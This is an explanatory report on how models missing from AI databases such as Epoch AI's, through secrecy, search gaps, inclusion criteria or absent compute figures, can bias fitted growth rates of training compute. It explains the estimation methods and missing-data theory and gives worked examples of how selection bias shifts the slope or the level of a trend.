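# Missing models in AI databases and what they do to estimates of training-compute growth

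## What AI model databases record and how growth rates are fitted to them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in an AI model's final training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on a body of data. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, the image-recognition network AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP in 2012, and Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, a billion times as many.

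Estimates of how fast training compute grows come from databases of models, and Epoch AI keeps what it describes as the largest public one. Researchers usually take every model with a release date and a compute figure, plot the logarithm of compute against the date, and fit a straight line. The databases are incomplete. Epoch AI's has few entries from before 2010, and most of its entries lack a compute figure. These gaps could make the estimated growth rate too high, too low or just less certain, depending on which models are missing and when they appeared.

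### Why forecasters track training compute

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues named compute, data and algorithmic advances as the fundamental factors behind progress in machine learning, and studied compute because it is the easiest to quantify. Compute is also a fair guide to a model's ability, since models trained with more of it generally perform better. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale. Compute is a less reliable guide when comparing models from different developers than within one developer's family of models, because data and training methods differ.

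Regulators also use training compute. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Epoch AI has pointed out that with any fixed threshold, regulators will have to either deal with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. How soon they face that choice depends on how fast training compute grows.

Small errors in that rate matter because growth compounds. Over five years, training compute increases about 1,000-fold if it grows fourfold a year and about 3,100-fold if it grows fivefold. Five-year forecasts that extrapolate these two historical estimates therefore differ by a factor of about three.

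### How Epoch AI estimates compute that developers do not report

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. More often, Epoch AI has to estimate it. Its paper *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods, one based on the model's architecture and the amount of training data, the other on the hardware and the training time.

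The architectural method amounts to counting operations. When a model turns an input into an output (a forward pass), each connection in the network costs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which determines how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The total is therefore three times the forward pass, repeated for every training example and for every epoch, an epoch being one complete run through the data:

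compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × epochs

For language models built on the transformer, the now dominant architecture, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training. Some models activate only part of their network for each input, and for these only the active parameters count.

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

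compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at around 30–50% for large distributed runs, with the rest lost to problems such as memory bottlenecks and network delays.

Both methods can be applied to Meta's Llama 2-70B, one of the best-documented recent models. Meta trained its 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, so the operation count is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta also reported 1,720,320 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100 processors. At a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 40% utilization, this gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by less than 10%. Epoch AI prefers the operation count when both methods are possible, because utilization is usually an assumption.

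Few developers disclose this much. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP from this figure, but had to assume a utilization of 30% and the number format, which determines the chip's peak speed. OpenAI did not disclose even the chip time for GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, so the recorded 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is based on secondhand reporting about hardware and training duration.

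When a model's architecture, data and hardware are all unclear, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from test scores. It takes models with known compute, fits a curve relating compute to score on each of many benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and uses the curves to find the compute that matches the undocumented model's scores. The method works best when the comparison models are about as efficient as the undocumented one. Because the estimates are derived from benchmark scores, they can't be used to study how compute affects those scores, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such work.

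Each entry has a label that gives its uncertainty as a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. These margins are wide, but they matter less in data that span twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten, or OOMs). Random errors above and below the true values add scatter around a fitted line without changing its slope, but an error that ran in one direction for recent models only would change it.

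### What the database contains

Epoch AI's database began as the dataset for the 2022 paper, for which Sevilla and colleagues compiled the training compute of 123 milestone systems, incorporating parts of three earlier collections. Entries now come from literature reviews, historical accounts, conference proceedings, the bibliographies of notable papers, older datasets and suggestions from the public. An automated web search looks for new models every week, and staff add others by hand. The most prominent releases usually appear within days, while less prominent ones may take months.

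A model needs little to enter the database. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires reliable documentation that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, a component that learns, and evidence that somebody trained the model, so a purely theoretical design does not qualify.

The bar for a notable model is higher, and it is the notable models that most of the published long-run trends describe. A model now counts as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

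- over 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- over one million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, typically on a recognised benchmark;
- comparable historical significance;
- notability at least as great as the above, in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

The cost criterion matters because cost and compute are correlated. A model that costs enough qualifies even if nobody cites it and it breaks no records, but cheaper models must meet another criterion. Once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, the 1% rule replaces the fixed sum, so a model that would have qualified on cost a few years earlier may no longer do so.

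Epoch AI also favors large models. Developers often release several sizes of the same design, and Epoch AI preferentially enters the version with the most compute, adding others only if they are notable themselves. An older manual, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, explains that smaller versions were flagged for exclusion from statistical analysis so that one architecture would not be over-represented. This is a sensible rule against double counting, but it deliberately leaves some low-compute models out of the trend data.

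The criteria for notability have changed, but the dates of the changes are hard to determine. The *Guide*, whose edit history runs to February 2024, required 1,000 citations and had no cost criterion, and Epoch AI's 2024 trend study used the same rules. A September 2025 copy of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists development cost among the criteria. The higher citation threshold applied by June 2026, although the main Epoch AI database page still gives 1,000. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has entries for June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, but none mentions either change. Growth rates from different years may therefore be based on different definitions of "notable".

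Two other subsets depend on compute alone. Frontier models were among the ten with the most training compute when they were released, so the threshold rises as models grow. Epoch AI is not entirely consistent about this definition. *Records*, its guide to the database's fields, uses the top five instead, and its count of 138 frontier models is based on that definition. Large-scale models are those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a fixed threshold. (In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues used "large-scale" differently, for systems whose training compute was well above that of others from about the same date.)

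### How much of the field the database covers

On 13 June 2026, Epoch AI's database held 3,545 models. Epoch AI calls its coverage before 2010 "quite sparse", with 215 models against 3,306 afterwards, and says that the early entries come from textbooks and reviews rather than a systematic search. It calls coverage of deep-learning models from 2010 to 2018 fair but less thorough than in later years, with 131 language models and 152 vision models. Coverage is most thorough since 2018, with 1,801 language models and 536 vision models, although the newest releases are added with a lag. Coverage of specialised domains such as audio generation is probably worse in all periods.

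The early entries average fewer than four models a year across six decades, and the later ones about 200 a year. These are counts of the models Epoch AI found, whereas coverage is the share of all models in a stated population that the database records. Nobody has published the total number of models needed to calculate that share. Part of the jump from 131 language models to 1,801 must reflect the growth of the field, but it is impossible to tell how much from the counts alone. Epoch AI's labels "sparse", "fair" and "most thorough" are informed judgements by the people who did the searching.

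A model in the database also needs a compute estimate to be included in a compute trend. The June statement leaves the number of models with estimates blank, but *Records* gives a later count of 1,429 out of 3,731, or 38%. The share is low partly because the inputs for estimating compute are often missing. Epoch AI has a parameter count for 64% of models, the type of training hardware for 32%, the number of chips for 23% and the training time for 15%, so the inputs to the hardware method in particular are seldom all available.

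Restricting the data to notable models cuts the number further. In the same count, 1,128 models (30%) met at least one notability criterion, and many of those have no compute estimate. For its most recent fit to notable models since 2010, Epoch AI started with a database that it said held over 2,700 models. After it removed models that were not notable, were too old, or lacked a date or a compute figure, 428 remained.

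### Fitting the line

If compute grows by a constant factor each year, its logarithm rises by a constant amount, and the points lie along a straight line. The fitted model is

log10(C) = a + b × t

where C is training compute in FLOP and t is the release date in years. The slope b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year. The intercept a sets the level, the height of the line. Ordinary least squares chooses the pair that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible, which gives

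b = Σ(t − mean t)(y − mean y) / Σ(t − mean t)²

with y standing for log10(C) and the sums running over all recorded models.

Every model in the sum counts as one point, whether a university group trained it on a single chip or a large company trained it on tens of thousands. The line therefore describes average log compute among the recorded models and can be far below the largest of them. A model released near the middle of the period has little influence on the slope, because t − mean t is close to zero, while a model released near either end has much more.

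Training compute varies enormously, even among models released in the same year. In 2023, PeptideBERT, a small biology model from Carnegie Mellon University, used 4.9 × 10^16 FLOP, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 5 × 10^25. These two notable models were released a little over three months apart and differ by nine orders of magnitude. In the fit to 428 notable models, release date accounts for 60% of the variance in log compute (R² = 0.60). The unexplained variance is large enough that the mix of recorded models could affect the fitted line.

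Authors report the slope as a yearly growth factor, in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or as a doubling time. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that the compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024. The base-10 logarithm of 4.1 is 0.61, so the slope is 0.61 OOM a year. Doubling is an increase of 0.301 OOM, the logarithm of 2, so it takes 0.301 / 0.61 = 0.49 years, or 5.9 months. A slope rounded to 0.6 OOM a year could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, which corresponds to a growth factor of about 3.5 to 4.5 a year.

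Published growth rates usually come with a 90% confidence interval. Epoch AI has computed this interval from the standard error of the slope and, in the 2024 study, by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the recorded models, refitting the line to each, and measuring how much the slopes vary. Both methods capture the uncertainty from having a limited number of scattered points. But they use only recorded models, so they cannot account for missing ones, and the interval can be narrow even when the slope is biased.

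### The latest published growth rates

The most recent figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated on 5 November 2026), is for the language models with the most training compute. A companion figure for notable models covers every domain and a longer period. The table lists both figures alongside the 2024 estimate, and missing conversions are calculated as above.

| Models | Period | Growth a year (90% interval) | OOM a year | Doubling time |
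|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language models (top five by compute) | Since 2020 | 5x (4x to 6x) | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| Notable models, all domains | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7x (4.3x to 5.2x) | 0.67 | 5.4 months |
| Notable models, all domains (2024 study) | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) | 0.61 | 5.9 months |

The headline above the newer notable-model fit gives 4.4x a year, but the table of results beneath it gives 4.7x. Epoch AI does not explain the difference. The headline figure may be left over from an earlier run of the same analysis. Either way, 4.4x lies within the newer fit's interval.

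The 5x and 4.7x figures describe different sets of models, although they are close. The 5x figure, for frontier models, covers a handful of very large language models over a few years. The 4.7x figure averages over many kinds of systems since 2010, including game-playing systems, protein models and image generators. A missing low-compute model could therefore change the 4.7x figure without affecting the 5x figure, which depends on knowing the compute of the very largest models. Records of that compute have become sparser. A data summary that Epoch AI published no earlier than July 2026 still names Grok 4, by then at least a year old, as the largest known training run.

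## The different ways a model can be missing

A model can be missing from a compute trend for five reasons. Its developer may have kept it secret. It may be public, but nobody at Epoch AI found it. Epoch AI may have found it but left it out under its criteria, or listed it without a compute figure. It may also be so new that nobody has added it yet. A plot of compute against date doesn't distinguish these cases, because the model has no point on the plot in any of them. The effect on the estimated growth rate depends on whether the missing models differ from the recorded ones, which in turn depends on why they are missing.

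### How compute and date affect the chance of being missing

In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) searched for models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and warned that some laboratories may build an unknown number of such models without announcing them. Most high-compute models come from companies, which are free not to publish. Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models among the possible reasons why compute at the top of the field seemed to grow more slowly between 2016 and 2022. If that explanation is right, models trained with more compute are more likely to be kept secret. But small models can also stay secret inside commercial products whose makers disclose no technical details, so it is unclear how compute affects secrecy overall. Secrecy was probably less common when most machine learning was academic, because companies had less to protect.

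Whether Epoch AI finds a public model depends on how its staff search. On Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, Rahman and colleagues looked only at models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. On Papers With Code, a site that collected papers and benchmark results, they checked the top model on each benchmark with over 100 evaluations, and every model with at least a billion parameters. These filters suit a search for large models, but they miss small models that top no leaderboard. Little-cited papers are also easier to miss, and they tend to describe cheaper experiments. Sevilla and colleagues expected little-cited papers from decades ago to be harder to find than recent ones, because archives hold them less consistently. A model's chance of being missed therefore depends on both its compute and its date.

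Epoch AI's criteria depend on compute by design, through the cost threshold and the preference for the largest version of a model. They also depend on date, because a recent paper has had less time to reach 5,000 citations. Sevilla and colleagues found their criteria hard to apply to models from 2020 onward and chose those models subjectively. They then removed five of their 123 systems because the log compute of each was more than two standard deviations below the average for systems published within a year and a half of it. The removed systems often came from relatively new domains, such as poker and hide-and-seek.

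Whether a listed model has a compute figure depends mainly on how much its developer disclosed. Rahman and colleagues confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and found 86 more that might exceed it but lacked confirmed training details. Of the 81, 38 had downloadable weights (the finished model's parameters), and 86% of these used less than 10^24 FLOP. Falcon-180B used the most compute of the 38, about a fifth as much as GPT-4. Releasing weights reveals at least the parameter count, so this pattern suggests that disclosure becomes rarer as compute rises, though the comparison leaves out every model whose compute is unknown.

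Whether a model is missing because of late entry depends mostly on its date, since only the newest models are affected. It also depends indirectly on compute, because Epoch AI adds prominent models first and these tend to be large. The latest months of data therefore contain too many large models, but this gap, unlike the others, closes with time.

### What a complete database would contain

Coverage can be measured against at least three populations: every model ever trained, every published model and every notable model.

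Nobody could list every model ever trained. Developers often train the same system many times to choose settings such as the number of layers, and papers often leave these runs out. Anyone compiling the list would also have to decide whether each run, or each checkpoint saved during a run, counts as a separate model. Any database would cover a tiny share of all these models, and most of the missing ones would be small.

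Published models can at least be counted in principle. Epoch AI mainly aims to cover notable models, a much smaller group. A paper can reach the citation threshold years after publication, so a database that held every notable model today could be missing some next year even if no new models were released.

| Why the model is missing | Every model trained | Every published model | Every notable model |
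|---|---|---|---|
| Developer kept it secret | Missing | Outside the population | Outside, because Epoch AI requires documentation |
| Public, but nobody found it | Missing | Missing | Missing if notable |
| Not notable under the criteria | Missing | Missing | Outside the population |
| No compute figure | Figure missing | Figure missing | Figure missing if notable |
| Not added yet | Missing | Missing | Missing if notable |

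Epoch AI's full database includes models that its staff came across while studying algorithmic progress or AI for biology, whether or not they were notable, so it doesn't correspond to any of the three. The choice of research projects therefore affects which low-compute models are in the data. A growth rate fitted to every entry describes the models Epoch AI happened to record, and it is hard to say what larger group those models represent. The notable subset has a clearer meaning, though some of its criteria require judgement.

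### Missing at random, and not at random

The standard classification of missing data has three classes and grew out of Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Rubin asked when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to be missing and still draw correct conclusions. Let y be a model's log compute and x the other recorded facts about it, such as its date, developer and domain.

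- **Missing completely at random:** P(y recorded | y, x) is the same for every model. This would be true if Epoch AI deleted compute figures by tossing a coin.
- **Missing at random:** P(y recorded | y, x) = P(y recorded | x). The chance may vary with the recorded facts, but among models that share those facts it does not depend on compute.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance still depends on y among models with the same x. This would be true if a company published compute figures for its small models and withheld them for its large ones.

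The term "missing at random" is misleading, because data that fit it can have large and systematic gaps. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that even specialists had used the term inconsistently. They also noted that Rubin's original paper did not mention "missing completely at random". Some authors use the term "covariate-dependent" missingness completely at random when the chance that a value is missing depends only on fully recorded background variables. Gaps that depended only on release date would come close to this, since Epoch AI has dates for 3,718 of its 3,731 entries.

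An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that in one year universities and companies release equal numbers of models, with average log compute of 20 and 24, so the true average is 22. If every university discloses its compute but only a random half of the companies do, the average of the disclosed figures is 21.3. An analyst who knows which models came from companies can count each disclosed company model twice and get back to 22. But suppose half the company models are at 23 and half at 25, and companies disclose figures only for those at 23. The same correction now gives 21.5, and the analyst could not detect the error from the recorded data.

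The correction works in the first case because the analyst uses the type of developer. A straight-line fit of compute against date ignores it, so missing models can still distort the fit even when recorded variables fully explain why they are missing. The second case is harder because the analyst cannot tell from the disclosed figures alone whether the hidden ones are higher. Seaman and colleagues stress that "missing at random" describes an assumed model of how data go missing, which may not be the true process. For AI models, support for that assumption has to come from outside the compute figures, for example from companies' known disclosure policies.

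### Truncated and censored data

Data are truncated when whole cases are missing and nobody knows how many, and censored when the cases are recorded but their values are not. Models are truncated if they are secret, haven't been found, are too new to be in the database, or were excluded and Epoch AI keeps no record of them. A model listed without a compute figure is censored.

Many statisticians use "censored" more narrowly, for a value known only to be above or below some limit. Epoch AI has a similar field, which marks 521 models as possibly trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. The mark covers both confirmed and suspected cases, so it is not a firm lower bound. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues selected the suspected cases from models released in 2022 or later with unknown compute. They removed models with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion training data points, as well as fine-tuned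 models (existing models given further training). They then checked the rest by hand for signs, such as the hardware or the model's abilities, that compute was below the threshold.

*Censoring and truncation* (2007) emphasises that the two kinds of gap call for different methods. An analyst can count censored entries, see which years, countries and developers they come from, and may be able to estimate the missing compute from parameter counts or benchmark scores. None of this is possible for a truncated model, because it has no row in the database. Rubin's middle class is little help here, since it relies on recorded facts about the missing cases. Adding a model to the database helps even if its compute is unknown, because it turns a truncated case into a censored one.

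### Five difficult examples

**A little-cited speech recogniser of the 1980s.** *The Multi-Layer Perceptron as a Tool for Speech Pattern Processing Research* (Peeling, Moore and Tomlinson, 1986) discusses an early type of neural network and appeared in the proceedings of the Institute of Acoustics. The scanned paper's machine-readable text contains errors such as "nulti-layer perceptron", which a search for the correct term would miss. A recogniser that appeared only in a paper like this would be hard to find. Epoch AI draws its early entries from textbooks and reviews, so it would most likely find such a recogniser through a survey such as Lippmann's *Review of Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (1989).

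Epoch AI considers operation counting useful for older work that lacks hardware details, so it might well be able to estimate the recogniser's training compute once the model is found. But a recogniser with few citations, no record performance and no historical influence is not notable, so leaving it out does not make the set of notable models incomplete. It is missing from the set of all published models, and its absence there reflects its age and probably its low compute.

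**An antivirus product with an undisclosed model.** Rahman and colleagues cite the security products Darktrace and McAfee as typical cases of proprietary technical details. If independent sources confirm that such a product contains a trained model, Epoch AI can list the model without a compute figure, and the case is censored. Otherwise it is truncated. By contrast, IBM AntiVirus once included a neural network that its developers described in *Neural networks for computer virus recognition*. The network detected boot sector viruses, which infect the start-up area of a disk, and reached millions of PC users. Two products with the same purpose can therefore fall into different categories because their makers have different publication policies. The undisclosed model need not be large, and it could be notable at any size if it has over a million monthly users.

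**A commercial chatbot without a compute figure.** In April 2024, Epoch AI had no compute estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3 family of language models, although Rahman and colleagues thought it was probably among the largest models trained by then. This is a censored case, and the developer's identity explains part of the gap, since Anthropic ranks higher among developers of large models when the count includes unconfirmed ones. Knowing the developer may not help much in estimating the missing figure, though. If a company discloses compute for none of its models, an analyst would have to use data from other companies and assume that their models are comparable.

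Some chatbots have no model of their own to record. YouChat relied on OpenAI's GPT models, so a separate entry for it would count the same training run twice. Rahman and colleagues could not tell whether Salesforce's EinsteinGPT used an OpenAI model or a custom one, so it is unclear whether a model is missing in that case.

**Smaller sizes of a recorded family.** Llama 2 came in sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. If Meta trained the smallest on the same amount of text as the largest, it took a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI prefers to record the largest version, so a model's chance of exclusion depends directly on its compute relative to the rest of its family. A small version of a huge model can be absent while a much smaller model from another developer is present. Anyone can find the missing Llama 2 sizes in Meta's paper and calculate their compute. Whether they should be added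 depends on how the population is defined, since there is no gap if each family counts once.

**A model described only in Chinese.** Sevilla and colleagues did not expect the bias toward English to matter much, reasoning that most published research is in English. But only 53 of the 81 large models in the 2024 search had academic documentation. Rahman and colleagues translated phrases such as "chatbot", "trillion parameter" and "large AI model" into Chinese, searched for them on Baidu and read the first 100 results for each. They found many large models that had been truncated until then, because Epoch AI had not known about them despite their high compute.

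Two of the three search phrases favor large Chinese models, so a small one is still more likely to be missing. Epoch AI later automated its searches in 15 languages, including Chinese, aiming to find any model within three months of its release. Language should now delay a recent model's entry in the database more often than it keeps the model out permanently. The original searches went back only to 2020, so they would not have found a Chinese speech recogniser from 2015.

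## When missing models change the growth rate and when they change only the level

A gap in the database changes the estimated growth rate only if the error it causes in average log compute changes over time. Suppose a database records only the half of each year's models that used the most compute. Its average is too high every year, but if the error is the same number of orders of magnitude each year, the fitted line is too high and its slope is still correct. The estimated growth rate is wrong when the database misses different kinds of model in early and late years, or misses the same kind to a different extent.

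### The error at a single date

Let y be a model's log compute and p the chance that the database records it with a compute figure. A model with twice another's chance contributes, on average, twice as much to the recorded total. The mean of the recorded models is therefore close to E(py) / E(p), where E stands for the average over all models released at that date. The covariance of y and p, which measures whether they rise together, is E(py) − E(p)E(y). Rearranging gives

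recorded mean − true mean = Cov(y, p) / E(p)

This difference, or excess, is positive if high-compute models are more likely to enter the database, negative if low-compute models are, and zero if compute doesn't affect entry. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives the same formula for online surveys in which people decide whether to take part.

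In the earlier invented year, university models averaged 20 and were recorded with probability 1, while company models averaged 24 and were recorded with probability 0.5. E(p) is 0.75 and the covariance is −0.5, so the excess is −0.5/0.75 = −0.67, and the recorded mean is 21.3 instead of 22.

Because the formula divides by E(p), a weak link between compute and recording can cause a large error when coverage is low. This is easier to see in an equivalent version, published by Meng in 2018, that Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, apply to surveys. For models it becomes

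excess = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

where f is coverage, σ is the standard deviation of log compute, and ρ is the correlation between a model's log compute and whether the database records it. At 1% coverage, a correlation of only 0.05 produces an excess of half a standard deviation. At 50% coverage, the same correlation produces a twentieth of one.

The excess may not shrink as coverage improves. If some models have no chance of entering the database and the rest all have the same chance, the excess equals the share with no chance multiplied by the difference in average log compute between the two groups. Bethlehem warned that as internet access spreads, the people still without it may differ more and more from everyone else, so a web survey's error may not fall. The same could happen with AI models. Suppose a database misses half of one year's models, and these average 1 OOM below the recorded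 ones. Ten years later it misses only a fifth, but these are the most obscure and average 2.5 OOM below. The excess is 0.5 OOM in both years, so the missing models don't change the estimated growth rate.

### From the error in the level to the error in the slope

If true average log compute rises along a straight line, the recorded average at date t is a + b × t + B(t), where B(t) is the excess. Fitting a line to the recorded models gives, on average, the true slope b plus the slope of a line fitted to the excess:

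bias in slope = Σ(t − mean t) × B(t) / Σ(t − mean t)²

The sums run over the recorded models. If B(t) is constant, the numerator is zero, so the bias is zero. If B(t) changes steadily by D orders of magnitude over T years, the bias is D / T orders of magnitude per year.

| Missing models | Excess over time | Fitted growth |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | Zero | Right, but less precise |
| Low-compute models, equally at all dates | Positive and constant | Right, with the level too high |
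| Low-compute models, mostly in early years | Positive and falling | Too low |
| Low-compute models, mostly in recent years | Positive and rising | Too high |
| High-compute models, mostly in recent years | Increasingly negative | Too low |

Losing half the models at random doesn't bias the estimated growth rate, but it makes the standard error of the slope about 1.4 times as large. Published confidence intervals already include this extra uncertainty. The slope also stays unbiased if the chance of recording a model varies from year to year, as long as that chance doesn't depend on compute within a year.

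If a model's compute doesn't affect its chance of entering the database, missing models leave the estimated growth rate unbiased only when the true trend is straight. Suppose average compute grew by 0.2 OOM a year for ten years and then by 0.6 OOM a year for ten more, with equal numbers of models released each year. A single line fitted to all the models has a slope of 0.40 OOM a year. If the database holds a random tenth of the models from the first decade and all of those from the second, the slope rises to 0.48, because most of the models in the fit now come from the second decade. Fitting a separate line to each decade avoids the problem, and Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate lines before and after 2010.

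When low-compute models are missing at all dates, the estimated growth rate is unaffected only if the cutoff rises with the trend. The rule that Sevilla and colleagues used to remove low-compute outliers has such a cutoff, because it compares each system with others of about the same date, but it may not have removed systems evenly across dates. Some of the removed systems came from work on hide-and-seek and the card game Hanabi, and the papers on both in the study's bibliography date from 2019. If most of the five removed systems were that recent, removing them raised the later end of the trend line and made growth look faster.

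A fixed cutoff, by contrast, can lower the estimated growth rate. *Sample Selection Bias*, an encyclopedia article, describes a study by Hausman and Wise (1977) of how education affects income among people earning less than $15,000. Highly educated people more often earn above that limit, so more of them are left out, and education appears to matter less than it does. A fixed minimum on compute similarly makes growth look slower. Suppose average log compute starts at 22 and grows by 0.6 OOM a year, with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. Models above 10^23 FLOP average 23.5 in the first year and 25.1 five years later, a rise of 0.31 OOM a year. A growth rate fitted to Epoch AI's large-scale models, which all exceed 10^23 FLOP, could therefore be about half the wider field's rate.

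If the missing low-compute models are mostly from early years, the early averages are too high and the later ones about right, so the estimated growth rate is too low. This would happen if little-cited papers from the 1980s had become hard to find while those from the 2020s were easy to find.

When low-compute models are missing mostly from recent years, the estimated growth rate is too high. This can happen even if the people compiling the database work as hard as ever. If they find 100 low-compute models every year while the number released rises from 200 to 2,000, coverage of these models falls from 50% to 5%, and the recorded average compute drifts further above the true average.

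If companies stop disclosing training compute for their largest models, those models will be missing from the recent data, so the recent averages will be too low and growth will look slower than it was. Losing small models from the same years would have the opposite effect, and the two could cancel.

### A worked example

Suppose the log of training compute at each date follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude (OOM), and its mean rises by 0.6 OOM a year. In year 0 the database records only the half of models that used the most compute. The upper half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the database's average is 0.8 OOM too high. By year 10 the database records every model, and its average is correct.

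If the excess falls steadily from 0.8 OOM to zero over the 10 years, it lowers the estimated slope by 0.08 OOM a year. If the database instead records every model in year 0 and only the upper half by year 10, the estimated slope is too high by the same amount.

| | OOM a year | Growth a year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trend | 0.60 | 4.0x | 6.0 months | 1,000x |
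| Low-compute half missing at first | 0.52 | 3.3x | 6.9 months | 400x |
| Low-compute half missing at the end | 0.68 | 4.8x | 5.3 months | 2,500x |

A forecast also depends on the level of the line, so it is much further off when the recent small models are missing than when the early ones are. When the early small models are missing, the line is correct in year 10 and 0.4 OOM too low by year 15, a factor of 2.5. When the recent small models are missing, the line is already 0.8 OOM too high in year 10 and 1.2 OOM too high by year 15, a factor of 16.

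An analyst can't tell from the slope alone which models are missing. If the database records everything in year 0 but is missing the upper half of models by compute by year 10, perhaps because companies have become secretive, the fit again gives 0.52 OOM a year, just as it does when the early small models are missing. The forecasts would differ greatly, though, because the line is now 0.8 OOM too low in year 10, whereas with the early small models missing it is correct there.

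These results depend little on the assumption that the excess falls steadily. If coverage of the low-compute half rises by ten percentage points a year instead, the excess falls faster at first, but the fitted slope is still between 0.52 and 0.53 OOM a year. The results depend more on how many low-compute models the database misses. If it misses only half of them in year 0, the excess starts at 0.27 OOM and the fitted slope is 0.57 OOM a year, or 3.7x a year.

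The error also grows in proportion to the spread, and 1 OOM is probably too small for real data. The latest fit, to 428 notable models, has a slope of 0.67 and an R² of 0.60. If the release dates have a standard deviation of three to four years, those values imply a spread of roughly 2 OOM around the line. The same gaps would then change the slope by 0.16 OOM a year instead of 0.08.

If the spread is 1 OOM and the database holds 400 models released evenly over the ten years, the 90% confidence interval in the first biased case is about 0.49 to 0.55, which excludes the true value of 0.60. With 1,600 models and the same pattern of gaps, the interval is half as wide but still centred on 0.52.

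### Whether a bias can stay constant

Some large surveys depend on the idea that a biased sample can still track a trend. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a group at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed Facebook users in the United States and received about 250,000 responses a week. The survey overestimated vaccination rates. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run it, replied to critics that its purpose was to detect changes, which it could do if its biases stayed constant or changed slowly. They compared its estimates over time with official figures for each state and found correlations mostly above 0.8.

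This is weaker support for a growth rate than it appears, because it rests on Kendall's correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Vaccination rates kept rising, so a survey that exaggerated the speed of the rise could still have scored close to 1. In a passage that Reinhart and Tibshirani quote, Bradley and colleagues reported that this survey and another run by the Census Bureau both "significantly overestimate the slope of vaccine uptake over time". The survey was good enough to show that vaccination was rising, but estimating compute growth also requires an accurate slope.

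Errors are also less likely to stay constant in compute trends because the trends cover longer periods. The survey's designers expected its errors to stay constant "over relatively short periods of time", which is reasonable when comparing one week with the next. Compute trends cover at least several years and sometimes seventy, during which publishing habits, search methods and the kinds of developer have all changed.

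Ecologists face the same difficulty when they combine old museum specimens with recent sightings by volunteers. In *ROBITT*, a checklist for studies of ecological trends, Boyd, Powney and colleagues (2022) ask researchers whether their data represent the whole population of interest and, separately, whether the data cover the same part of it over time. They call the answers to the second question "crucial" for estimating trends. If naturalists record a species in one place in the first period and another in the second, a difference between the places can look like a change over time.

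Epoch AI's database has a similar break between its early entries, mostly from textbooks and reviews, and its recent ones, from news, leaderboards and automated searches. Textbooks cover influential models, which did not necessarily use much compute. For example, the database includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, for its historical significance, although no paper is devoted to it. Models that rank high on leaderboards usually use more compute. If this difference is general, the database overstates typical compute more for recent models than for old ones, which makes growth look too fast. This is a guess based on how the sources work, since nobody has measured the overstatement in either period.

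### Sevilla and colleagues' own predictions

Sevilla and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to their own dataset in Appendix H of the 2022 paper. Under "Small sample size", they asked how their results would change if they had, for example, 1,000 models. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A larger dataset would draw a greater share of its models from little-cited papers.
2. Little-cited papers tend to describe cheaper experiments that use less compute.
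3. Adding such papers uniformly across the eras would lower the fitted lines without changing their slopes.
4. Recent little-cited papers are easier to find than those from decades ago, so a larger dataset would gain low-compute models mainly in later years. This would make the doubling time before 2010 slightly longer.
5. In recent years, the largest models seem to have doubled more slowly than the others. Adding more small models would therefore shorten the average doubling time.

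Under "Selection bias", they added that their criteria favor large, recent models, and that a higher proportion of these lengthens the estimated doubling times.

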